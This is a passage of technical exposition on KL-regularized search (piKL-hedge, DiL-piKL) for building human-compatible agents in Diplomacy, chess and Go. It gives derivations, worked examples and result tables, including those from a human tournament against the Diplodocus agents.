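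Lerer and Peysakhovich's imitation term rewarded an agent for giving high probability to a few observed actions. An anchor policy trained by imitation assigns probabilities in every position, including those that no human game reached, so the penalty always applies. In unusual positions, however, the policy may be a poor guide to human play.

### The best policy against fixed opponents

Suppose for now that the other players' policies don't change, and let $Q(a)$ be the score that the player can expect from action $a$. The player wants the policy that maximizes

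$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take the logarithm of the solution and solve for $Q(a)$:

$$Q(a)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tau(a)}+\lambda\log Z.$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the terms in $\tau$ and leaves

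$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer. The same formula describes the ideal result of penalized training for language models.

The formula multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose France has three options. People choose an attack with probability 0.60, a support order with probability 0.39 and a convoy with probability 0.01. The expected scores are 0.10 for the attack, 0.14 for the support and 0.20 for the convoy.

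With $\lambda=0.1$, the factors are $e^{1}\approx2.72$, $e^{1.4}\approx4.06$ and $e^{2}\approx7.39$. Multiplying them by the human probabilities gives 1.631, 1.582 and 0.074, which sum to 3.286. Dividing each product by this sum gives the second row of the table. The third row comes from the same calculation with $\lambda=0.01$.

| Policy | Attack | Support | Convoy | Expected score | Divergence from anchor |
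|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.117 | 0 |
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.121 | 0.03 |
| $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.194 | 3.96 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent plays almost like a person and gains less than half a percentage point. With $\lambda=0.01$, it usually plays the convoy that people almost never choose. Always playing the convoy would produce a divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$. The penalty would be 0.46 with $\lambda=0.1$, far more than the convoy could gain, but only 0.046 with $\lambda=0.01$.

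When $\lambda$ is very large, every factor $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ is close to 1 and the policy is nearly identical to the anchor. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, small differences in value produce very large ratios between these factors, so almost all the probability goes to the highest-value action that has nonzero probability under the anchor.

An action with anchor probability zero stays at zero for every positive $\lambda$, however good it is, because the formula multiplies by $\tau(a)$. Neural networks rarely give a legal action a probability of exactly zero, but Jacob and colleagues' agent considers at most 30 actions per player, drawn from the imitation policy's more likely actions. It cannot play any action outside this list, even without a penalty.

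### piKL-hedge: several players learning at once

In Diplomacy, $Q(a)$ depends on what six other players are choosing at the same moment. Jacob and colleagues handle this with *piKL-hedge* (policy-regularized hedge). It extends hedge, a relative of regret matching that gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with how well the action would have done so far. PiKL-hedge adds the anchor to this rule. In the notation that Bakhtin and colleagues use in their 2022 paper, it works as follows:

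1. Every player starts with a list of candidate actions, the anchor's probability for each, and an average value $Q^0(a)$ of zero.
2. In round $t$, every player draws an action from the policy
$$\pi^t(a)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right\}.$$
3. Every player works out what each of its candidates would have earned against the actions the others drew. It then updates the average $Q^t(a)$ for each candidate.
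4. After the last round, every player averages its policies over all rounds. The agent draws its real orders from its own average policy.

The temperature $\kappa$ flattens the policy in early rounds, so the players try many actions while the averages are still unreliable. It shrinks over the rounds, and once it is negligible, the exponent becomes $Q(a)/\lambda+\log\tau(a)$. The policy is then proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the solution for fixed opponents. Setting $\lambda=0$ instead gives ordinary hedge.

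The search in Diplomacy stops after 512 rounds, so $\kappa$ never reaches zero. The researchers set it to 0.3 times the standard deviation of the player's score, divided by $\sqrt{t}$. If that standard deviation is 0.05, $\kappa$ ends at about 0.0007. This is negligible compared with a penalty weight of 0.1 but not with one of 0.001, so at the smaller weight the formula only roughly describes what the search computes.

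### How the penalty selects a convention

In the earlier game, two allies each received 1 for attacking the same target, and chance decided whether they settled on Austria or Turkey. Now suppose that people attack Austria 80% of the time and that both allies receive a penalty for departing from this habit.

With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalized game has only one equilibrium, in which each ally attacks Austria with probability 0.96. Attacking Turkey together is no longer an equilibrium, because the penalty favors Austria so strongly that even an ally who expects an attack on Turkey won't reliably join it. The allies also coordinate better than two people would, since two players who each independently attack Austria 80% of the time would choose the same target only 68% of the time.

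With $\lambda=0.1$, the Turkish convention remains stable. Each ally incurs a penalty of about $0.1\times\ln(1/0.2)\approx0.16$ for following it, but would lose nearly 1 by switching alone. After the penalty, the Austrian convention is worth more (about 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the Turkish one), but learning can still end at either.

The effect of the penalty depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the stakes. If matching is worth $s$ instead of 1, a penalty weight of at least $s/2$ is always enough to leave a single equilibrium in this game. When a coordinated attack is worth four percentage points of score, $\lambda=0.1$ is therefore more than enough, while $\lambda=0.001$ leaves both conventions stable. In Diplomacy, an agent with a weak penalty needs other ways to keep its conventions human, such as a list of candidates drawn from human play and a value network trained on human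 games.

### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues proved two main results about piKL-hedge. The one that applies to any number of players and any payoffs limits how far the average policy $\bar\pi$ can be from the anchor after $T$ rounds:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\tau)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{R^T}{T}+D\right).$$

$D$ is the largest possible difference between two scores. $R^T$ is the player's total regret, measured in penalized scores, and $R^T/T$ approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A player can always follow the anchor, which incurs no penalty, and no other policy can score more than $D$ higher. So if a player's average regret is small, its average penalty cannot be much larger than $D$.

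The bound is loose. In the French example, the scores differ by at most 0.10, so the bound is 1 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 10 for $\lambda=0.01$. The actual divergences are 0.03 and 3.96. If $D$ is 1, the full range of Diplomacy scores, then $\lambda=0.001$ gives a bound of 1,000, which rules out almost nothing, so an agent's similarity to humans at a weight that small has to be measured.

The other result is that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach an equilibrium of the penalized game, which is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Neither player could gain more than $\lambda\beta$ in the original game by deviating, where $\beta$ is the logarithm of $1/\tau(a)$ for the action least likely under the anchor. If that action has probability 0.01, then $\beta\approx4.6$, and the possible gain is at most 0.046 with $\lambda=0.01$. If any action has probability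 zero under the anchor, $\beta$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears, because the player can never choose that action and it might be the winning one.

In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues strengthened this result. They proved that, in two-player zero-sum games, the latest round's policies converge as well as the averages, and the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. The example of the two allies shows why the equilibrium need not be unique in games with cooperation.

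In seven-player Diplomacy, the bound on distance from human play still holds, and each player's average regret still vanishes, meaning that no single fixed policy would have done noticeably better for that player over the simulated rounds, after penalties. The theorems don't guarantee that the seven policies approach an equilibrium, that they approach the same one in every run, or that the agent is safe against opponents who play differently. They also treat one turn as a complete game with known payoffs, but in Diplomacy a neural network estimates those payoffs. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the agent plays well with people.

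### Quantal response: the case without human data

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to $\pi(a)\propto e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, a standard model of imperfect players in economics. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey described in 1995, every player makes mistakes, and the probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one. Each player's action values reflect the others' mistakes.

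In the French example with $\lambda=0.1$, a uniform anchor gives probabilities of 0.19 for the attack, 0.29 for the support and 0.52 for the convoy. The human anchor gives 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. Quantal response, which corresponds to the uniform anchor, assumes only that people make larger mistakes less often, so it predicts that they will choose the convoy more often than not. The human anchor adds information about which actions people tend to consider, which makes piKL-hedge a generalization of quantal response.

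Jacob and colleagues illustrated the uniform case with Colonel Blotto, a two-player game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three fields and tries to win the most fields. As $\lambda$ rose, the policy moved closer to the anchor and became easier to exploit.

### The penalty hidden in chess and Go programs

Programs for chess and Go had been using a similar penalty without their designers intending it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned these games by self-play, chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search runs many simulations from the current position. In each one it follows a single line of play, and at every position on the way it picks the move with the highest value of

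$$Q(a)+c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the move's average result so far, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total for all moves in that position. The policy $\tau$, called the prior, comes from a neural network. The second term directs early simulations to moves with a high prior probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, a value network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages of the moves that led there. After the search, the program plays each move with a probability based on its share of the visits.

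The designers of AlphaZero had crafted this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that the shares of visits approximate the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi).$$

Each simulation visits a move whose share of visits is no higher than its share in the exact solution. This raises the move's share of visits, so the search keeps correcting its visit shares towards the solution.

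This divergence has its arguments the other way round from the one in piKL-hedge, and the solution is slightly different:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,\tau(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the French example with $\lambda_N=0.01$, this gives 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88. The usual attack keeps about 6% of the probability, compared with 0.2% under the exponential formula, because this direction of the divergence makes it expensive to give up a human habit entirely.

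For long searches, the weight $\lambda_N$ is roughly $c/\sqrt{N}$, so the prior matters less as the search continues. An agent's similarity to its prior therefore depends on both $c$ and the number of simulations $N$.

AlphaZero learns its prior from its own searches, so the prior does not model human play. Jacob and colleagues replaced it with policies trained to imitate humans. For chess they used the Maia models. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from the following two years. Each search used only 50 simulations. The table shows how often the most probable move matched the human's, and how often the model with search beat the same model without it.

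| Setting | Maia1900: accuracy | Maia1900: wins | Go: accuracy | Go: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| $c=10$ | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| $c=5$ | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| $c=2$ | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| $c=1$ | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| $c=0.5$ | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With $c=2$, search raised Maia1900's accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% and the Go model's from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 percentage points. Over most of the range of $c$, the agent became both stronger and more human-like. With $c=0.5$, it was stronger still but predicted human moves less accurately than the model without search. This may be why earlier researchers, who used the settings of a standard chess engine, found that search made Maia's predictions worse.

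Search may help because it supplies the calculation that imitation policies lack. Other results fit this explanation. In three-minute games between players rated 1900 to 1999, search improved accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. In games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move, it improved accuracy by 2.2 points, though with a larger margin of error. The gain was also greater for stronger players. For Maia1100, which imitates players rated 1100 to 1199, the best setting added only 0.2 points.

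Search also improved predictions of the whole distribution of human moves, not just of the most common move. However, the games that measured strength were between programs, so they show that search makes an imitation policy much stronger, but not that the resulting policy plays as well as the people it imitates.

### Results in Diplomacy

Tree search of this kind doesn't work in Diplomacy, because the value of an action depends on the orders that the other players submit at the same time. Jacob and colleagues therefore used piKL-hedge in an agent called piKL-HedgeBot. Like SearchBot, it searches one turn ahead with an imitation policy and a value network trained on human games. The imitation policy is also the anchor, both for the agent and for its model of the other six players.

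The researchers tested six settings of the penalty weight, including zero. The table gives the score of one piKL-HedgeBot among six imitation agents and its average score in a pool of eight agents. Each pool also included RMBot, which searches by regret matching without a penalty, so its score serves as a comparison.

| Penalty weight | Among six imitation agents | In the mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
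|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1 ± 1.4 | 15.6 ± 0.6 | 36.8 ± 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 44.2 ± 1.7 | 29.9 ± 0.7 | 31.7 ± 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 52.7 ± 1.7 | 32.9 ± 0.7 | 31.3 ± 0.7 |
| 0.0001 | 49.7 ± 1.7 | 31.8 ± 0.7 | 31.8 ± 0.7 |
| 0.00001 | 46.9 ± 1.7 | 31.9 ± 0.7 | 32.2 ± 0.7 |
| 0 (ordinary hedge) | 46.5 ± 1.7 | 31.7 ± 0.7 | 32.2 ± 0.7 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent played better than the imitation policy and predicted human orders in 226 held-out games about as accurately, at every level of human skill. Against six imitation agents it scored 21.1%, whereas a seventh imitation agent would average 14.3%. Jacob and colleagues describe this as a factor of 1.4, though the figures imply nearly 1.5. The agent was still weak among agents that search without a penalty, and it scored only a little above parity in the mixed pool.

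With $\lambda=0.001$, the agent scored about six percentage points more than unregularized hedge when playing among imitation agents, and it predicted human orders about six percentage points more accurately. The difference in score is more than twice its standard error. In the mixed pool, the agent's advantage over RMBot was only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The pool result is therefore better evidence that a mild penalty does no harm against varied opponents than that it helps.

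Agents trained by self-play predicted human orders far less accurately. DORA's most probable order matched the human's 29.1% of the time, and HumanDNVI-NPU's matched 37.8%. HumanDNVI-NPU had done well among human-like agents, so it had remained fairly compatible with them even though its own choices had become much less human.

In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, no penalty weight made search clearly more accurate than imitation. Search depth may be part of the reason. In chess, even 50 simulations can follow a forced sequence for several moves, whereas piKL-HedgeBot searches one turn ahead and relies on the value network for everything later. The value of an action in Diplomacy also depends on a guess about what six other players will do, so the search may add errors as well as useful calculation.

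### Why a mild penalty can raise the score

The penalty can improve the agent's score because the search is partly wrong about both what the other players will do and what the resulting boards are worth. If both estimates were exact, the penalty could never help, since it gives the agent a reason to choose something other than the highest-scoring action.

The agent chooses its moves as if the other players will follow the policies its search computes for them. Without a penalty, human habits affect those policies only through the choice of candidate moves. The search might predict, for example, that Germany will support a French attack because the two moves fit together in the simulated equilibrium, when a human-like Germany would attack instead. The penalty applies to all seven players, so it makes the predicted Germany more human-like and the agent's reply better suited to a human-like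 partner. This would be consistent with Jacob and colleagues' observation that a human anchor appears to help slightly when some of the other agents are human-like. The penalty helps little against opponents who search for unpenalized equilibria themselves, which fits its smaller benefit in the mixed pool.

Errors in the value network are another reason for the penalty. The network learned from human games, so it is probably less accurate on positions that follow from orders people rarely give. A search that picks the highest estimate will often pick an overestimate. With the penalty, the agent needs a larger estimated advantage to choose an unusual action, so it acts on fewer overestimates. Jacob and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for a result in the card game Hanabi, where a weakly penalized agent outscored an unpenalized one that used the same learned model of the hidden cards.

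The penalty also favors the more human choice when two options have nearly equal estimated scores. Suppose two ways of arranging a joint attack differ by 0.0005 in estimated score, which could easily be noise. With $\lambda=0.001$, this difference multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by only $e^{0.5}\approx1.6$, so the choice still depends mostly on human preference. With $\lambda=0.00001$, the formula would multiply the ratio by $e^{50}$, so a difference that may be noise would determine the choice. This may explain why the score among imitation agents falls back to the level of ordinary hedge at the smallest weights.

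Each experiment used one penalty weight for all players, so the results don't show whether the gain at $\lambda=0.001$ came from predicting the other players better, restraining the agent's own choices, or both. Bakhtin and colleagues later used several penalty weights, which allowed the agent to expect human-like play from others while playing more strongly itself.

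## Planning for human-like players while playing more strongly

PiKL-HedgeBot used the same penalty weight to predict the other six players and to choose its own moves, so it could play more freely only by expecting the others to play less like people. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two uses by training an agent called Diplodocus to expect fairly human-like play from the others while hardly restricting its own moves.

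### Two penalty weights instead of one

Let $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ be the weight that the search assumes for every player when it predicts the turn, and $\lambda_{\text{agent}}$ the weight with which the agent then chooses its own move. During the prediction, the search applies $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ to the agent as well, because the other players don't know that it plays differently from them. Extreme values of the two weights produce three familiar policies:

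| $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{agent}}$ | What the agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| Any value | Very large | The imitation policy |
| Very large | Zero | A best response to the imitation policy |
| Zero | Zero | An equilibrium of the ordinary game |

An agent with a single KL weight can only move between imitation and equilibrium. A second weight also lets it move towards a best response to the other players and adjust how human-like it assumes they are.

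The earlier game of the two allies shows why this is useful. People attack Austria 80% of the time, so an agent that imitates them matches a human ally in 68% of cases. Unpenalized self-play may settle on attacking Turkey, which matches the human ally only 20% of the time. An agent that plays the best response to people attacks Austria every time and matches in 80% of cases. This agent needs only an accurate prediction of its ally, with no penalty on its own choice, to follow the human convention more consistently than people do.

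### Why a best response to imitation falls short

If the imitation policy predicted people perfectly, an exact best response to that policy would score at least as well against them as any other agent. Any weakness of this approach must therefore come from errors in the imitation policy or from failure to learn the best response.

Imitation policies are known to play worse than the people they imitate, so they make some bad moves too often. Suppose an order would lower Germany's score by ten percentage points whatever France does. People rarely give this order, but the imitation policy assigns it a probability of 20%. France can gamble on the blunder, gaining ten points if it happens and losing two otherwise. Against the imitation policy, the gamble gains $0.2\times10-0.8\times2=0.4$ points on average, so France's best response is to gamble.

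A penalized prediction corrects part of the error, because it assumes that Germany also cares about its score. With $\lambda_{\text{pop}}=0.1$, the probability of the blunder becomes

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-1}}{0.2\,e^{-1}+0.8}\approx 0.084,$$

and the gamble now loses about one point on average. The correction can also go too far. If people really did blunder 20% of the time, the more cautious agent would miss an opportunity.

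A best response can also overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the imitation network that people don't share. Training will find these peculiarities because it favors whatever scores well against the network. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore expected such an agent to do very well against imitation agents and less well against others.

The same problem affects estimates of a position's value. In Diplomacy, players who are losing often form a *stalemate line*, a row of units that support one another so well that no attacker can break through. The line holds only if its owner gives accurate orders every turn. An imitation policy eventually makes a mistake, so a value network that estimates results under imitation play for the rest of the game will underrate the line.

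To measure these disadvantages, the researchers trained BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation policy. They used the same training procedure as for Diplodocus, except that one player in each game had a penalty weight of zero and the other six had a practically infinite one. Meta's later agent, Cicero, also did not rely on imitation alone. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues call pure imitation a brittle model of other players, and they too gave the agent's own moves a smaller penalty weight than its predictions.

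### DiL-piKL: players with different penalty weights

A single value of $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ assumes that everyone departs from the anchor policy equally readily. Human players vary more than this. Some calculate carefully and others play by habit, and the same person may do either on different turns. *Distributional lambda piKL*, or DiL-piKL, therefore replaces the single weight with a probability distribution over several weights, which its designers call player types. Each round of the search works as follows:

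1. For every player, the search draws a weight $\lambda$ from that player's distribution.
2. It computes the player's policy for this weight with the same formula as piKL-hedge, using the average values found so far, and draws an action from that policy.
3. It works out what each candidate action would have earned against the actions drawn for the other players, and updates the averages.

Over many rounds, each player faces a mixture of opponents, some kept close to the anchor policy and others barely constrained by it. The search produces a separate policy for each weight on the KL penalty.

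The mixture changes how the search predicts mistakes. Suppose the anchor policy gives equal probability to two of a player's candidate actions, but one has a lower expected score. The table gives the predicted probability of the worse action, first for a single weight of 0.01 and then for an equal mixture of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

| Score lost by the worse action | Single weight of 0.01 | Mixture of four weights |
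|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 47.5% | 31.0% |
| 1 percentage point | 26.9% | 18.6% |
| 10 percentage points | 0.005% | 6.7% |

The single weight predicts players who barely notice small differences and almost never make large mistakes, while the mixture predicts players who usually notice small differences but occasionally make a serious mistake. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the mixture's fatter tails may make the model more robust to different playing styles. They also found that sampling the weight worked better in practice than fixing it.

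The drawback of drawing the weights from a mixture is that play is less closely tied to human conventions. Suppose that matching the ally's target is worth four percentage points and that both allies' weights come from the same mixture. The predicted ally then attacks Austria 96% of the time in one equilibrium but Turkey 69% of the time in another, because the types with small weights follow whichever target is more popular. With a single weight of 0.1, the second equilibrium would not exist.

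The human-like types still influence which equilibrium the search finds. They favour Austria from the opening rounds, when the least restrained types still choose almost at random. The ally's draws therefore lean towards Austria, and the other types usually follow. The search can still reach the other equilibrium by chance, so it helps if the networks that guide it also favour human conventions.

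DiL-piKL provably has vanishing regret for every type, measured by that type's own penalized score. As with piKL-hedge, this guarantee doesn't determine which convention seven Diplomacy players will settle on.

### RL-DiL-piKL: using the search in self-play

Jacob and colleagues had applied the KL penalty only when choosing moves during a game, using networks trained on human play. RL-DiL-piKL also uses the penalized search during reinforcement learning. It replaces the search in DORA's training loop with this one, and starts from human-trained networks instead of random ones.

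The researchers trained the anchor policy on human games selected much as for SearchBot, some played with messages and some without. One input to the network specifies whether the game allows messages, and for this work they set it to no-press. Self-play training then repeats these steps:

1. The proposal and value networks start as copies of the networks trained on human games. The anchor policy and the distribution of penalty weights stay fixed throughout training.
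2. At each position, the current proposal network suggests up to 50 candidate actions for every player.
3. DiL-piKL runs for 256 rounds on these candidates, with the value network scoring the boards that result. DORA used regret matching at this point.
4. The program draws one of the weights at random and plays the policy that the search found for it. As in DORA's training, it sometimes tries a random candidate instead.
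5. The value network learns to predict the expected score under the policies from the search. The proposal network learns to predict the policy of a randomly chosen type.
6. The updated networks return to step 2 and guide the next games.

Unlike HumanDNVI's searches, every search in RL-DiL-piKL includes the original anchor policy. If the proposal network begins to favour an unusual way of arranging supports, types with a large weight on the KL penalty will still prefer the human arrangement, and the next update trains the network on their choices too.

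The weight is drawn at random in steps 4 and 5 so that the proposal network learns to suggest both human-like actions and stronger, less human ones. The games also reach positions that result from both kinds of play, so the value network learns to judge them. With this extra variety, the researchers found that they no longer needed DORA's double-oracle search for new actions.

The value network learns what a position is worth if everyone keeps playing like the mixture of types. These players make fewer blunders than the imitation policy, so a stalemate line keeps more of its value. They are also more human-like than DORA's copies, so a plan that depends on an ally's support has a high value only if a human-like ally is likely to give it.

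The researchers trained *Diplodocus-Low* with penalty weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, and *Diplodocus-High* with 0.01 and 0.1. Both populations therefore contained a very human-like type, but the stronger type in Diplodocus-Low's population could depart much further from human play.

### How Diplodocus chooses a move

In actual games, both versions use the same settings. On each turn, the proposal network samples up to 30 likely actions for each player. The search then draws each player's weight from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. After the search, Diplodocus plays the policy for the smallest weight, 0.0001.

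At this weight, the penalty is tiny. If the anchor policy gives an action a probability of one in a million, always playing that action produces a divergence of $\ln 10^6\approx13.8$ and a penalty of 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points of score, which even a small estimated advantage can outweigh.

Stopping the search after a limited number of rounds further reduces the influence of human preferences. With 256 rounds and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the player's score, the temperature $\kappa$ ends at about 0.0009, nine times the penalty weight. The piKL-hedge formula then raises the anchor probabilities to the power $\lambda/(\kappa+\lambda)\approx0.1$. If two actions have equal estimated scores and people choose one 100 times as often as the other, Diplodocus will choose it only about 1.6 times as often.

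On the first turn, the search instead draws weights between 0.01 and about 0.32, and Diplodocus plays at 0.01. The one-in-a-million action would then incur a penalty of 14 percentage points. The researchers chose this stronger anchor to make the agent's openings more varied and more human-like.

### What keeps Diplodocus compatible with people

After the first turn, the penalty ties the agent's own moves only lightly to human play. Diplodocus may therefore get most of its compatibility with human players from predicting that others will play like humans and from value estimates that assume the game will continue with human-like play. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute its success to much the same two features, but they did not report an experiment that changed only the weight on the agent's own moves, so this explanation remains an inference.

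The details of training support this, with one qualification. Diplodocus can only play actions that its proposal network suggests, and this network learned partly from types with a weight of 0.1, which play almost like the anchor policy. Human data therefore also influence the agent's moves by shaping the list of candidates. The list can still include moves that depart from human habits, because the network also learned from less restrained types. Since Diplodocus-High trained with no types weighted below 0.01, its candidates are probably more human-like than those of Diplodocus-Low.

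In another experiment, human-like predictions during a game helped considerably only when the agent had also learned from self-play. Switching the search from ordinary hedge to DiL-piKL hardly improved the score in the agent pool when the networks were trained only by imitation, but raised it considerably with networks from RL-DiL-piKL. The comparison changed the value and proposal networks together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

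DipLLM, the language-model agent, learns to play the penalized policy itself, whereas Diplodocus uses its more heavily penalized policies mainly to predict other players. Xu and colleagues generated positions with DipNet, ran piKL-hedge on them with DipNet as the anchor, and trained the model to reproduce the resulting policy.

### Strength and prediction accuracy during training

Bakhtin and colleagues tested several agents at intervals during training. They measured each agent's strength by its score against six copies of HedgeBot, which searches without a penalty and uses networks trained on human games. They measured its similarity to people by how accurately it predicted human orders. All the agents used the same search settings in the test games, so differences in score came from what their networks had learned.

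Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially during training while its prediction accuracy stayed high. DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures. The comparison with DNVI is more informative because DNVI also started from human networks. It shows that the continuing penalty preserved something that starting from human networks alone did not.

The accuracy figures are for the proposal network before any search. In Diplodocus-High, this network learned to predict types with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, but in games the agent searches and then plays at 0.0001. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the agent's model of other players stayed human-like, but only weak evidence of how human-like its own moves were.

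### Results against other agents

The researchers next tested the agents in the mixed pool of eight baselines, with 1,000 games for each agent. Parity is again about 14.3%, and each score has a standard error of one percentage point.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| DNVI | 15% |
| HedgeBot | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |
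| FPPI-2 | 9% |
| SearchBot | 7% |
| Anthony and colleagues' imitation agent | 6% |

The two Diplodocus agents lead by eight points or more, far beyond the sampling error. They also beat BRBot by at least ten points, as expected if a best response to the imitation policy overfits to it.

However, the pool favoured Diplodocus. Five of its eight baselines chose their moves with DiL-piKL, and one of those five had also trained by penalized self-play. Diplodocus predicts its opponents with the same algorithm, so it could model most of them unusually well. BRBot was trained against players who follow the imitation policy, but none of the eight baselines followed that policy alone. The results show that Diplodocus plays well against penalized, human-like agents, but games with people are a better test of the two approaches.

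### The tournament with people

For the final test, the researchers recruited 62 people from Diplomacy mailing lists and webdiplomacy.net, ranging from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six humans and one agent, which was either Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, BRBot or DORA.

All players were anonymous. The humans knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was, so they could not simply join forces against it. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. Each turn lasted at most five minutes. To keep games to a few hours, the researchers gave each one a 20% chance of ending at the start of every game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913 onwards. The players knew these probabilities, and the agents had trained with them.

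The table shows the four agents and the three highest-ranked people. The ranking includes the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games.

| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Human | 4 | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| Human | 5 | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
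| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The Elo ratings adjust the scores for the strength of the opposition and for the powers each participant played. The adjustment for powers matters because the researchers estimated that starting as France was worth 102 Elo points more than starting as England, a larger gap than the 62 points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot.

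Both Diplodocus agents scored about three standard errors above parity, so they were clearly stronger than the average opponent. The six humans in Diplodocus-High's games averaged about 12%. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two agents had the highest average scores. Two people had higher averages, but one (35%) had played only two games and the other (29%) only one.

Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that Diplodocus played at least at the level of the experts in the tournament. They acknowledge that the wide margins of error leave open whether it was better than the best human players. The highest-ranked person averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of six points.

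The Diplodocus paper acknowledges that the tournament doesn't clearly show Diplodocus to be stronger than BRBot. Diplodocus-High scored four percentage points more, but the standard error of the difference is nearly six points. The two Diplodocus agents together averaged 26.5%, compared with BRBot's 23%, and that difference could also easily be due to chance. Diplodocus led by much more in the agent pool, but the opponents there suited it. The human games therefore provide only weak evidence that predicting a mixture of player types works better than predicting pure imitation.

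The evidence against self-play from scratch is stronger. DORA scored 14 points less than Diplodocus-High, almost three times the standard error of the difference, and ten points less than BRBot. But DORA also made tactical blunders, so unfamiliar conventions can't explain the whole difference.

The tournament results are somewhat less certain because the contractor who ran the games mistakenly ended some of the first 80 or so earlier than the rules specified, with too many finishing between 1909 and 1911. The researchers corrected the problem as soon as they noticed it, but until then both people and agents had been planning for a different distribution of game lengths. Players who build up slowly would have suffered most, but it isn't clear from the published results whether the error helped or harmed any of the agents.

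### What three experts thought of the agents

Scores from anonymous games don't show what an agent is like as an ally. Experienced Diplomacy players learn one another's styles and use this to decide whom to trust. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore asked the three experts who judged DORA to assess seven games by each of the other agents, again without knowing which agent was which. No two experts saw the same games.

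| | Strongest | Most human-like | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Expert 2 | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High |
| Expert 3 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts preferred a Diplodocus agent on every question, but they disagreed sharply about the individual agents. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and praised its tactics, sense of direction and recovery from losing positions. Expert 3 called it very strong and said some of its moves were unlike a human's but better. Expert 2 called it "very weak". In that expert's games, it often abandoned its own position for questionable adventures. As Germany, for example, it held Edinburgh, a centre across the North Sea, while its own country was under attack.

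The experts disagreed about its cooperation too. Expert 3 found that it signalled alliances in very human ways and matched its supports well with its allies' moves. Expert 1 also liked its efforts to work with others, but saw it reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes squander the trust it had built. Expert 2 saw many meaningless support orders and few useful ones.

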